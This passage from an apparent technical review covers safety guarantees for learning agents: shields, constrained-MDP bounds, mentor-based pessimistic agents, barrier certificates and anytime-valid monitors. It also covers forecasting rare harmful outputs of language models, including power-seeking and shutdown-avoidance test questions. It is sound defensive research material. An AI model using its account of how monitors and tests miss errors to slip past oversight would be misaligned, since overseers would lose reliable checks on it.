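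The gradient algorithm used 168 million training runs on the same problem. The policy it selected had a return of 4.295 and a true violation probability of 12.60%. In about 602,000 fresh runs, the measured violation rate was 12.62%, or 12.79% with the margin, so the algorithm accepted the policy. The best randomised policy the researchers found had a return of 4.510, about 5% higher.

The second experiment simulates a battery in a standard 14-node test model of a power grid. The agent charges the battery, discharges it or leaves it idle. The discounted severity of line overloads may exceed 0.30 with probability at most 15%. The model has 176 states and 5 actions, and γ is 0.85, which puts the last step at 48. The algorithm chose from 145 simple policies, few enough to check one by one, so the assumption of a perfect planner held.

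With 5,000 samples per state and action, all 60 trials found the best of the 145 policies, which had a return of 4.464. The expected-cost method produced no policy until it had 20,000 samples, and its return could reach only 4.455 even with perfect knowledge of the model. Across all sample sizes, all 599 policies that passed the certificate met the rounded limit under the true model.

These results are unusually clean because the researchers could compare each certificate with the exact answer. They are weaker evidence about reward, since the gain on the power grid is 0.2% and the only baseline is an expected-cost limit derived from Markov's inequality, which is known to be very cautious. Neither experiment resembles an agent that runs indefinitely, because the artificial process usually passes through its eight states in about nine steps and the battery's costs after step 48 hardly count.

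### Shields

A *shield* checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks any that could break the limit. Training only has to find rewarding behaviour among the permitted actions, and safety doesn't depend on how well training went.

For an every-run limit, the test for an invariant safe set also supplies the shield. The shield allows an action if all its possible outcomes stay inside the set. If the state is hidden, the shield tracks the belief support and allows an action only if every support that could follow is also safe. Unlike the certificates above, this guarantee lasts forever. It requires the model to be right about which outcomes are possible, but not about their probabilities. If a sensor is noisy, as in the disk-cleaning agent's search for a backup, the shield may allow very few actions.

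A shield for a high-probability limit has to total the risk of the agent's actions over time. If it blocked only actions with a risk above 0.1%, the work-or-park agent could work forever. The shield can instead start with a risk allowance of 5%, subtract an upper bound on the hazard of each action taken, and block any action whose bound exceeds what remains. The lifetime probability of a violation is the expected sum of the hazards that the agent meets, and this sum can't exceed 5% on any run. The limit therefore holds for every policy, trained or untrained, as long as a risk-free action is always available. Under this shield, the work-or-park agent again has to park after 500 working steps.

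The same calculation works when the state is hidden if the shield computes each hazard from the belief. The agent can also be trained with the shield in place. If it observes the remaining risk budget, the agent can learn to save that budget for the most valuable risks, and it needs no penalty to make it stop.

Paternain and colleagues object that filters built from previously observed transitions guarantee safety only near situations they have already covered, and that overriding the agent's choice can reduce its reward. Training with the filter on should reduce the loss of reward, but the limited coverage is harder to avoid. When the disk-cleaning agent proposes a command that nobody has run on this server before, the filter has no data to calculate the hazard from, so it must either rely on a model of what the command does or block the command.

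## Can an agent keep the limit while it is still learning?

If the disk-cleaning agent learns on the company's servers instead of in a simulator, every file it destroys while learning counts towards the limit. It has to act before it has learned which commands are dangerous, and its risk estimates may be wrong.

### Misleading data and bad luck

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives a strong guarantee for an agent that is still learning. The agent works in *episodes*, runs of a fixed number of steps after which the environment resets. With probability at least 1 − ζ, the policy it uses in each of $K$ episodes keeps the expected cost within the limit. Liu and colleagues call this zero constraint violation.

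The probability ζ, which they write as δ, is the chance that unlucky data lead the agent to underestimate some risk. It does not set how often the agent may violate the limit. Suppose an episode has a cost of 1 if the agent destroys data, the limit is 1%, and ζ is 5%. Then there is a 95% chance that every policy the agent uses has a true risk of at most 1%. But if each policy's risk is exactly 1%, the agent is 99.996% likely to destroy data at least once in 1,000 episodes, and this would not violate the constraint.

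A statement about the agent's whole lifetime has to include both probabilities. If $p_k$ is the highest risk that the agent accepts in episode $k$, then

$$\Pr(\text{any violation})\le \zeta+\sum_k p_k .$$

Either the data mislead the agent at some point, or every policy is as safe as the agent believes and Boole's inequality applies. For example, a lifetime risk budget of 5% could allow 1% for misleading data and 4% for the policies. Over 1,000 episodes, that 4% allows a risk of 0.004% per episode. If there is no last episode, the per-episode risks $p_k$ must have a finite sum.

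The failure probability ζ counts only once if a single confidence statement covers all the agent's estimates for all time. If the agent instead relies on a new 99% confidence interval every month, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value within five years is 45%, assuming independent errors.

### Totals that grow and totals that cancel

Theorems about learning under constraints usually bound two running totals. *Regret* is the reward lost compared with the best policy that meets the limit. *Total violation* is the sum of the amounts by which each episode's policy exceeds the limit. The standard bound on both grows like $\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes, so the average excess per episode tends to zero, but the total can still grow indefinitely. Ignoring constants, it may reach 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million. If the limit is on the expected number of destroyed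 databases, these totals are the expected number destroyed beyond what the limit allows. For an agent that runs without episodes, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also proves a bound of order $\sqrt T$.

Violations can also be missing from the total, because episodes below the limit offset episodes above it. Suppose the limit is 1% and the agent alternates between a policy with a 2% risk and a policy with none. After any even number of episodes, the total violation is zero. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) explain that primal-dual algorithms have this weakness because they tend to oscillate around the best policy as they raise and lower the penalty on risk. The paper therefore counts only the positive excesses, called the *strong* violation, and gives the first primal-dual algorithm whose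 average strong violation tends to zero.

Their bound grows like $T^{0.93}$, which is 380,000 at a million episodes. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) reduces this to the order of $\sqrt T$. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) reduces it much further.

| Result | Strictly safe policy | Can safe episodes offset unsafe ones? | Total violation | Regret |
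|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first algorithm | Known | No | 0 | $\sqrt T$ |
| Liu and colleagues, second algorithm | Exists, with known cost | Yes | Bounded | $\sqrt T$ |
| Müller and colleagues | Exists | No | $T^{0.93}$ | $T^{0.93}$ |
| *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* | Need not be known | No | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Zuo and colleagues | Exists, with known slack | No | Near-constant | $T^{5/6}$ |

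Zuo and colleagues tighten the limit by a safety margin, which starts large and shrinks as the agent learns. If safe episodes may cancel out violations in others, only the sum of the margins has to cover the sum of the errors. Otherwise, the margin can shrink no faster than the errors do from one episode to the next. Ruling out cancellation raises the regret bound to about 100,000 at a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for a $\sqrt T$ bound, again ignoring constants.

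"Near-constant" leaves out powers of $\log T$, so even this total may keep growing very slowly. It also counts only the excess over a limit on expected cost, so a policy that uses its permitted 1% in every episode adds nothing to it.

### What slack pays for

The first algorithm of Liu and colleagues needs a policy that the designers already know to be strictly safe, with an expected cost $c^0$ below the limit $d$. The agent estimates rewards optimistically and costs pessimistically, adding to each measured average cost a margin that shrinks with the number of trials. It uses the safe policy until the pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between $c^0$ and $d$. From then on, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025)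 explains that without a safe policy to start from, the pessimistic estimates may rule out every policy early in learning.

The gap between $c^0$ and $d$ lets the agent experiment. Suppose asking a colleague carries a 0.2% risk of losing data and the limit is 1%. Even if an untested command were certain to destroy the data, the agent could run it with a probability of 0.8% and otherwise ask the colleague, and the expected loss would stay within 1%. Over 1,000 episodes, an agent doing this would almost certainly run the command at least once. Zero constraint violation therefore allows the agent to risk the data, as long as the expected loss stays within the limit.

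A lifetime limit allows far less. If the agent has a 5% budget and has to assume the command may be fatal, the probability that it ever runs the command can be at most 5%, so in at least 95% of runs it never finds out what the command does.

The main term of the regret bound is proportional to $1/(d-c^0)$, so halving the slack $d-c^0$ doubles that term. When the limit is zero, there can be no slack, so the theorem doesn't apply.

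If nobody knows a safe policy, the agent can search for one first. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the total violation by a constant times the length of this search, because with high probability every later policy is safe. This is a good result when the harm can be repaired, but if the harm is permanent, the search may be the most dangerous part of the agent's operation.

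### Traps

The episodic results above assume that the environment resets. If the agent destroys the database in one episode, it starts the next with the database intact. Without resets, the environment may contain *traps*, states from which the agent cannot recover.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of the agent's two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which until it has chosen. No algorithm can guarantee a good result without some further source of information.

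*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that exploring slowly does not let an agent avoid traps if it must also become optimal in every environment that a computer could simulate. "Optimal" here means only that the agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up, so an agent stuck in a trap can qualify. Even so, an agent with this guarantee ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability one. An agent is incapacitated if, after some point, it never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring about its own destruction.

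In the proof, an agent tries some course of action only finitely many times. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which one more try would bring the maximum reward forever. If the agent never makes that try, it isn't optimal in that environment. An optimal agent therefore has to try everything infinitely often, including any course of action with at least some fixed chance ε of destroying it. The probability of surviving $n$ such tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which tends to zero. The theorem assumes the true environment offers no way to approach the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

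An agent can avoid this by giving up the guarantee. In an example from the same paper, one action always earns 1/2 and the other may start to earn 1 at some unknown time. After a failed test at step 100, a Bayesian agent values another test at no more than about 0.455, which is less than 1/2, so it stops testing and may never find a better policy. Cohen and colleagues call this behaviour reasonable, which seems right if the agent could destroy something irreplaceable.

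### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

An agent can learn about traps without entering them if somebody who knows better makes some of its decisions. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can hand any decision to a *mentor*, which is a human or a policy that the designers trust. The agent assigns a probability to each of a countable set of world-models. At each step, it takes the most probable models until they cover a fraction β of its belief, then finds the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. If that value is zero, the mentor decides. The agent also samples a model of the mentor and a model of the world from its beliefs, and lets the mentor decide if, under those models, the mentor would get more reward by at least a random margin.

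Let $E$ be an event that the designers want to avoid, such as deleting a folder when the last search found no backup. They don't have to describe $E$ to the agent. If $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world-model μ, then

$$\Pr(\text{the agent is never the first to cause }E)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)} .$$

The theorem covers the agent's whole life, even if it runs forever. It assumes that the agent's models include the true world and the true mentor, that the true rewards stay above some positive minimum, and that a program can recognise $E$ within set limits on time and memory. The state may be hidden, because the models can depend on the entire history.

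The proof uses a model $\mu_E$ in which the world behaves normally until $E$ happens and gives no reward afterward. Until $E$ happens, no observation can distinguish $\mu_E$ from the truth, so its probability stays at a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the truth's. Misleading data can lower the truth's probability, but by Ville's inequality it falls to $1/c$ of its prior value in at most a fraction $1/c$ of runs. In the other runs, if β is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ remains among the models the agent considers. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or lets the mentor decide.

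The whole failure probability in this theorem comes from misleading data, and it doesn't accumulate over time. But making it small takes extreme pessimism. If $w(\mu)$ and $c_E$ are both one in a thousand, a 95% guarantee requires the agent to consider models that cover all but 0.000005% of its belief. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which would raise the probability the agent assigns to the true model.

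The theorem also requires that the history and the chosen action determine whether $E$ happens. "Destroying the only copy" doesn't qualify if the agent can't see whether another copy exists. If the designers instead define $E$ by the later report of a loss, the theorem ensures only that the mentor is in charge when the report arrives. Once the mentor has caused $E$, the theorem no longer protects against the agent repeating it.

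In the long run, the agent earns at least as much as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help tends to zero. The paper gives no rate for either, so the total number of requests may be infinite.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives rates for a simpler agent. Its true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes a reward of $-L$ is possible. When its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over for a step. Mentors also take over at random for longer stretches so the agent can learn from them. On all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps, the agent does about as well as its best mentor. If $L$ is large enough, the agent is never the first to cause $E$, and this guarantee has no failure probability.

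The share of the agent's time spent in random stretches falls toward zero, but very slowly. With the theorem's schedule and γ = 0.99, mentors are in charge about 70% of the time around step one million, 26% around step one billion and 4% around step one trillion. At one step a minute, the agent reaches step one million after nearly two years and step one billion after 1,900 years.

The expected number of safety requests is at most $\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$, which doesn't depend on $T$. But this bound grows in proportion to $L$, and the required $L$ doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises $E$. For a 100-bit program, $L$ has to be about $10^{30}$, up to an unknown constant factor. The actual number of requests may be far lower, but the theorem doesn't show that it is. Ebtekar and Cohen note that their agent is not computable and that experiments will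 have to show whether the trade-off between safety and performance is acceptable.

### Asking about unfamiliar states

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use Bayesian beliefs. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened before, so it equals one minus the hazard. The agent never observes payoffs and learns only from a mentor's answers, so it can learn even if it would never notice a violation.

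"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" assumes that if an agent takes the action a mentor recommended in a similar state, the extra risk is at most proportional to the distance between the two states. Under this assumption alone, an agent in general either keeps asking the mentor for help at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The agent can do better if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn.

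The agent then runs an ordinary learning algorithm that predicts the mentor's choice. If the mentor has already recommended the predicted action in a state within distance ε of the current one, the agent takes it. Otherwise it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. Each wrong prediction adds a hazard of at most a constant times ε, so the total extra risk is at most that amount times the number of wrong predictions.

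If a state consists of $n$ numbers and the agent runs for $T$ steps, the bounds on the share of steps with a request and on the total extra risk both shrink like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Without constants and logarithms, this expression is 3% after a million steps for $n=1$, 10% for $n=2$ and 53% for $n=10$. For $n=10$, reaching 1% would take $10^{44}$ steps.

The algorithm requires $T$ in advance. The standard remedy is to restart it for successive periods, each twice as long as the last. The bounds on the extra risk shrink almost geometrically from one period to the next, so their sum is finite, and designers can make it as small as they like by choosing a long enough first period. An agent with no end date can therefore, in principle, keep its extra lifetime risk within a budget, but it will continue asking indefinitely.

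The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to reward. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same initial state and makes all the decisions, so an agent that enters a trap gets no credit for doing its best there. The average reward lost per step tends to zero, even with infinitely many states and no resets. This result assumes that the agent sees the full state and can measure perfectly how far it is from earlier ones. An agent could treat its whole context as the state, but describing a context takes so many numbers that $n$, which appears in the exponent, would be very large. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

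### How much safety the mentor has to supply

These theorems guarantee that the agent will be nearly as safe as its mentor, which is a serious limitation if the mentor makes mistakes. If the agent asks 100,000 times in its first million steps, as in the case $n=2$, and one answer in 10,000 is fatal, the expected number of fatal answers is ten. Asking less often over time doesn't solve this, because the total number of requests still grows without bound. A lifetime limit therefore requires the mentor's hazards to have a finite sum too.

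The mentor may also face situations it would never have created because, as Ebtekar and Cohen point out, each mentor inherits the past actions of other policies. For example, a colleague who is reliable on a familiar server may give a fatal answer about one the agent has spent a month reorganising.

Still, the theorems don't simply assume their conclusion, because the mentor only has to choose safe actions, which is easier than recognising every dangerous one. Cohen and Hutter's example is a dangerous sequence of actions so complicated that a human would never carry it out, but also wouldn't see the danger. The agent can also outperform its mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, the pessimistic agent learns to favour the better one. But pessimism blocks good novelties as well as bad ones, so the agent may be unable to achieve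 something that no mentor could match.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, object that there may not be enough human supervisors for a growing number of AI systems. They replace the mentor with the option to *abstain*, which always earns zero. Acting can earn at most 1 but may lose any amount, and similar inputs have similar rewards. Their agent acts only on inputs close enough to a familiar one where acting is known to earn more than zero. If the inputs come from a fixed distribution, its average regret tends to zero. But if every input is far from any familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee this, and the agent should always abstain.

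Relying on abstention also assumes that abstaining is safe, as parking is in the work-or-park example. A surgical robot halfway through an operation may have no such safe action.

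## How can one check that a limit is met?

The simplest check is to run the agent many times and count violations. If the agent has a constant hazard $h$ per step, the probability that it completes $n$ independent test steps without a violation is $(1-h)^n$. This is below 5% if $h$ is more than about $3/n$, so after $n$ steps without a violation, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the hazard is at most about $3/n$.

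Ten thousand safe steps give an upper bound of 0.0003 on the hazard per step. At that hazard, the probability of a violation reaches 5% after 171 more steps. In general, $n$ safe steps support a claim of at least a 95% probability of no violation for only about $n/58$ more steps. To support that claim for a year at one step a minute, the tester needs about 31 million safe steps, or 58 years of testing. A thousand copies of the agent could complete those steps in three weeks, if their tests are independent and resemble real use.

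No finite test can show that an agent will stay within a limit forever. An agent with a per-step hazard of $1/(100n)$ passes an $n$-step test 99% of the time, yet is certain to cause a violation eventually. Estimating a model from the data has the same problem, since a negligible error can make an invariant safe set disappear. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which such an error makes the best policy in the estimated model certain to fail in reality. By contrast, a small enough error in the model reduces discounted reward only slightly. A discounted limit is therefore easier to test, but only because it gives so little weight to late violations.

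### What prior knowledge adds

A tester who already has evidence about the agent can promise more. With a uniform prior over the hazard, $n$ safe steps let the tester promise about $n/19$ more with 95% probability, three times as many as before. But the uniform prior is a strong assumption. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, ask the tester for only a few probabilities, such as the chance that the hazard is below one in a million, and then use the worst prior that fits them. Under the uniform prior, promising 46 further successes with 99% probability takes 4,602 runs without a failure. Under the worst prior that fits just three of the probabilities implied by the uniform prior, the same promise takes 46,861.

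The most useful thing an assessor can add is a probability that the hazard is exactly zero. Suppose it is 90%, and nothing is known about the other 10%. By Salako and Muhammad's formula, 10,000 safe steps then support a 95% probability of safety over about 31,000 more, instead of 171. But the worst-case probability of staying safe forever remains 90% however long the test lasts, because the other 10% could all belong to hazards too small for the test to reveal. It can rise only if the assessor has reason to think such hazards unlikely. If the prior probability of these tiny hazards is 1%, enough testing raises the worst-case probability of lifetime safety to almost 99%.

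Those probabilities have to come from evidence other than the test, such as a proof or a very simple design. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses the example of a nuclear protection system simple enough that it may contain no faults. The paper also drops the assumption that tests are independent. Without that assumption, a long run of successes may eventually reduce confidence in a bound on the failure rate, because the successes may be correlated, but this can't happen if the system might be free of faults.

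Confidence in a finite promise depends on the ratio of past to future use, as *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows with numerical examples. Operators can use this by starting small. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", a method from Bishop and colleagues in which an operator deploys vehicles in stages and uses each stage's safe record to support a promise about the next. Each promise covers a finite period, so the operator has to renew the argument for as long as the vehicles operate.

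### Certificates

With a model of the agent and its surroundings, a checker can prove a bound without running the agent at all. The proof takes the form of a *certificate*, a function $B$ on the states that is never negative, is at least 1 on every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from any safe state:

$$\mathbb{E}[B(s_{t+1})\mid s_t]\le B(s_t).$$

The probability that a violation ever occurs is then at most $B(s_0)$. To see why, freeze the process at its first violation, at step $\tau$. The average of $B$ at any later step $T$ is still at most $B(s_0)$. But $B$ is at least 1 on the runs that have violated the limit by then and at least 0 on the rest, so its average is at least $\Pr(\tau\le T)$. Therefore

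$$\Pr(\tau\le T)\le B(s_0)\quad\text{for every }T,$$

and since the right-hand side doesn't depend on $T$, the bound also holds for the whole infinite run. This is Ville's inequality. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) compares it with Markov's inequality, which gives the same bound for a single moment. Ville's inequality covers all moments at once at no extra cost.

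Take the work-or-park agent, which has a hazard of 0.0001 when it works, and let its policy be to work for 500 steps and then park. With $k$ working steps left, set $B=0.0001k$. Set $B=0$ once the agent has parked and $B=1$ after a violation. The average of $B$ after one more working step is

$$0.0001\times1+0.9999\times0.0001(k-1),$$

which is slightly less than $0.0001k$ when $k$ is above 1 and equal to it when $k$ is 1. The function is therefore a valid certificate, and it starts at 0.05, so the lifetime risk is at most 5%. (The exact figure is 4.88%.)

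If parking has a hazard of even one in a billion, the certificate fails. $B$ rises on average in the parked state unless its value there is already 1, and a bound of 1 is useless. This restates the invariant-set theorem in terms of certificates.

Hidden state is less of an obstacle in checking a limit than in planning, because the checker can make $B$ a function of both the true state and the agent's memory, even though the agent sees only part of this information. A file loss that the agent never notices still counts as a violation in the proof.

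Finding the function is the hard part. One always exists in a known model, because the exact probability of a future violation satisfies all three conditions. *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions of this kind for infinite horizons. But calculating that exact probability usually takes too much computation, so researchers look for a simpler function, such as a polynomial, that gives a looser bound. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) notes that such functions can be hard to find because they must never rise on average.

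### Why weaker conditions run out

A common way to relax the requirement is to let $B$ rise by up to a constant $c$ per step on average. Functions of this kind are called *c-martingales*, and according to *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025), most certificates for systems with random disturbances use them. The same argument now gives

$$\Pr(\tau\le T)\le B(s_0)+cT.$$

The bound on the probability of a violation grows with every step. For an agent that runs forever, with $B=0$ on safe states and $c=0.0001$, the bound is 5% at step 500 and reaches 100% at step 10,000, after which it is uninformative. No lower bound would hold indefinitely, because this agent is certain to cause a violation eventually. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) also describes bounds on the risk of leaving a safe set, and these rise to 1 over time.

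A bound that loosens over time can still be good enough. If the parked agent has a hazard of one in a billion per step, the earlier certificate works with $c$ set to that hazard. Over ten years at one step a minute, the bound is 5% + 0.5% = 5.5%.

Controllers that check only the next moment have a similar problem, because small risks accumulate. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2021) instead calculates the probability of staying safe over a longer period and constrains each action to keep it at or above the target. With this constraint, the controller needs to check only the immediate future when it acts. The guarantee covers either the time left until a fixed end date or a window that moves forward with the agent, as in the limit of Shen and colleagues.

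### From samples to an infinite horizon

Wu and colleagues combine test data with a certificate to get a guarantee that doesn't weaken as the system keeps running. They consider a system whose next state is $f(x,d)$, where $x$ is the current state and $d$ is a random disturbance. They know $f$ and the set of possible disturbances, but they don't know how likely each disturbance is and have only a finite number of independent samples of $d$.

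They first look for an invariant safe set, one that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. This doesn't require any probabilities, so it doesn't use the samples. They then look for a function $g$ that is zero or negative outside the safe set and grows by at least a factor $r>1$ at each step until the system reaches the invariant set. Since $g$ can't exceed some maximum $H$, a system that starts with $g\ge\beta$ must arrive within

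$$K=\lfloor\log_r(H/\beta)\rfloor+1$$

steps. If $g$ starts at a tenth of its maximum and doubles at each step, for example, $K$ is 4.

Requiring this growth for every possible disturbance would often rule out all useful functions. Wu and colleagues require it only for the $M$ disturbances in the sample. If $g$ has $m$ adjustable coefficients and

$$M\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac1\zeta+m\Big),$$

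then with confidence $1-\zeta$, a new disturbance preserves the growth with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, from every certified state outside the invariant set. The system therefore reaches the invariant set safely with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^K$. After that it faces no further risk, so $(1-\varepsilon)^K$ is also a lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever.

Their main experiments use $\varepsilon=0.03$ and $\zeta=0.001$. These values require about 1,500 samples for a polynomial with 15 coefficients (their implementation needs one extra coefficient). The guarantee is 97% if the system needs one step to reach the invariant set, 86% for five steps and 63% for fifteen. Raising the fifteen-step guarantee to 95% would take about 13,400 samples. The number of samples needed depends on how long the system takes to reach the set, not on how long it runs afterwards.

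In the first example, the state is a point in a disc. Each step multiplies its distance $x$ from the centre by $0.5+(0.4+x^2)d$, where $d$ lies between −1 and 1. In the worst case the factor is $0.9+x^2$, so the invariant set consists of the points with $x^2\le0.1$, which make up 10% of the disc. A worst-case method can't certify any other points. Using samples expanded the certified region to 87% of the disc. For one starting point outside the invariant set, the sampling method guaranteed safety forever with probability 94%. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) presents an earlier method for finite horizons, whose bound for the same point falls to about 5% after 100 steps.

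These bounds are valid but very conservative. The disturbances in this example cluster so tightly around zero that even a point at the edge of the disc leaves it only if $d$ is more than five standard deviations above its mean.

Wu and colleagues tested nine systems, including one with six dimensions. In every system, the region with at least an 80% chance of staying safe forever was larger than the region the worst-case methods could certify. The smallest such region covered 19% of the safe set, where the worst-case methods certified 6.5%, and the largest covered 98%, where they certified 89%. Each calculation took between 23 seconds and about 16 minutes. They also ran 1,000-step simulations of one system, and the share of safe runs was above the certified bound.

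The samples support the guarantee for $K$ steps, and extending it to all later steps depends entirely on the assumption that the dynamics and the limits on the disturbances are known. If disturbances slightly outside the assumed set are possible, the invariant set may not be invariant, and the samples drawn so far would not show it, however many there are. The guarantee also applies only to a system that follows fixed rules, so an agent that changes its policy needs a new certificate. For the disk-cleaning agent, somebody would have to write down how every command changes the server.

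### Monitoring in operation

The model may be wrong, so it makes sense to keep checking it while the agent runs. If an ordinary statistical test is repeated, however, the errors accumulate, as they do with monthly confidence intervals. Weekly tests of a correct model, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm within a year.

Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, avoid this by having the monitor bet against the model. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets all of it at every step, on terms that would not increase it on average if the model were right. If the model is right, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, by Ville's inequality. An alarm set at 20 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 5% over the whole run, even if the run never ends,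 and however often anyone checks.

In the disk-cleaning agent's model, the search wrongly reports a backup for 20% of folders that have none. Someone could check this rate by planting test folders without backups. The monitor's wealth doubles each time the search wrongly reports a backup and falls by a quarter otherwise. If the model is right, the wealth changes by an average factor of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1 per folder. If the true error rate is 40%, the wealth tends to grow, going from 1 to 20 after about 29 test folders.

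The false-alarm guarantee does not limit missed alarms, since a monitor that never bets meets it without ever raising an alarm. How fast a monitor detects an error depends on what information it uses. Kurečka and colleagues simulate an agent on a line of 13 cells with a wind that the model leaves out. A monitor that learned about each cell separately took about 2,100 steps to raise the alarm, one that used the cells' coordinates took about 350, and one that used only the probability the model had assigned to each outcome took about 1,200. This last monitor could not detect the wind at all if the agent moved left and right equally often, because the model's errors in the two directions cancelled out.

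The method also works with partial observations, but then it tests only the model's predictions of what the agent observes, so an error that affects only hidden losses won't trigger an alarm. Betting on violations is of little use when they are irreversible, because there is no real evidence until the first disaster happens. The monitor has to watch for more frequent and less harmful failures instead, such as false search results.

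*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring a deployed language model as detecting a change, because prompts, users and the models themselves all shift after release. If the monitor restarts with a new 5% allowance after every model update, false alarms accumulate again. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) instead keeps a single wealth running across updates. In one test, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters replaced one with 1.5 billion in a question-answering system. The alarm went off in at most 2.5% of runs when the error rate stayed at the permitted level, and in at least 92.5% when performance drifted.

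### Forecasting rare behaviour

A yes-or-no test wastes information if the tester can measure how close the model came to misbehaving. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the *elicitation probability* $p$ of each test query, which is the probability that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. If a deployment receives $n$ queries and the model answers each once, the probability that the behaviour appears at least once is

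$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

Most of this risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest $p$, and a small test may not include any of them. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate, using the score $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$ for each query. Extreme-value theory suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score decreases roughly linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

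For example, suppose that the top 1% of test queries have $p$ of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in 100,000. Between these two points, $-\ln p$ falls by a sixth, from 13.8 to 11.5. If it falls by a sixth again each time queries become ten times rarer, two more reductions bring it to 8.0, so the worst query in 100,000 should have a $p$ of about 0.03%.

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the method used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest $p$ in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases and too low in 34%. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases. The first method did better on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though answers to such questions may not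 predict what a model does in open-ended work.

The forecasts reach much further than the $n/58$ rule, under which 1,000 safe queries support a promise about 17 more. But they depend on an assumption about the shape of the tail, which Jones and colleagues tested over at most three orders of magnitude, and only with test queries from the same source as the deployment queries. They suggest also using the method during deployment to forecast how much longer the risk will stay low. The method can't support a promise about an unlimited number of queries, because if the straight line continued indefinitely, the highest $p$ would approach 1.

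Measuring a small $p$ can take thousands of samples per query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs 10 to 20 times fewer. The method alters the model's internal activations to make harmful answers common, samples from the altered model, and weights each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. About 500 samples are then enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The estimate is right on average, but if the altered model hardly ever gives some kind of harmful answer, the sample may contain none of that kind, and the estimate will then nearly always be too low.

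Their results also show that a single answer per query reveals little. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once, but answered 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. Harmless-looking changes of wording could change the probability of an answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one phrasing is weak evidence about another.

### Limits per hour

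Engineering standards usually limit the rate of failure without specifying a lifetime. Certification guidance for large passenger aircraft requires each catastrophic failure condition to have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. This figure comes from dividing a target of one in 10 million for all the aircraft's systems among an assumed hundred such conditions. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four *safety integrity levels*. For systems that operate continuously, each level sets an upper limit on dangerous failures per hour.

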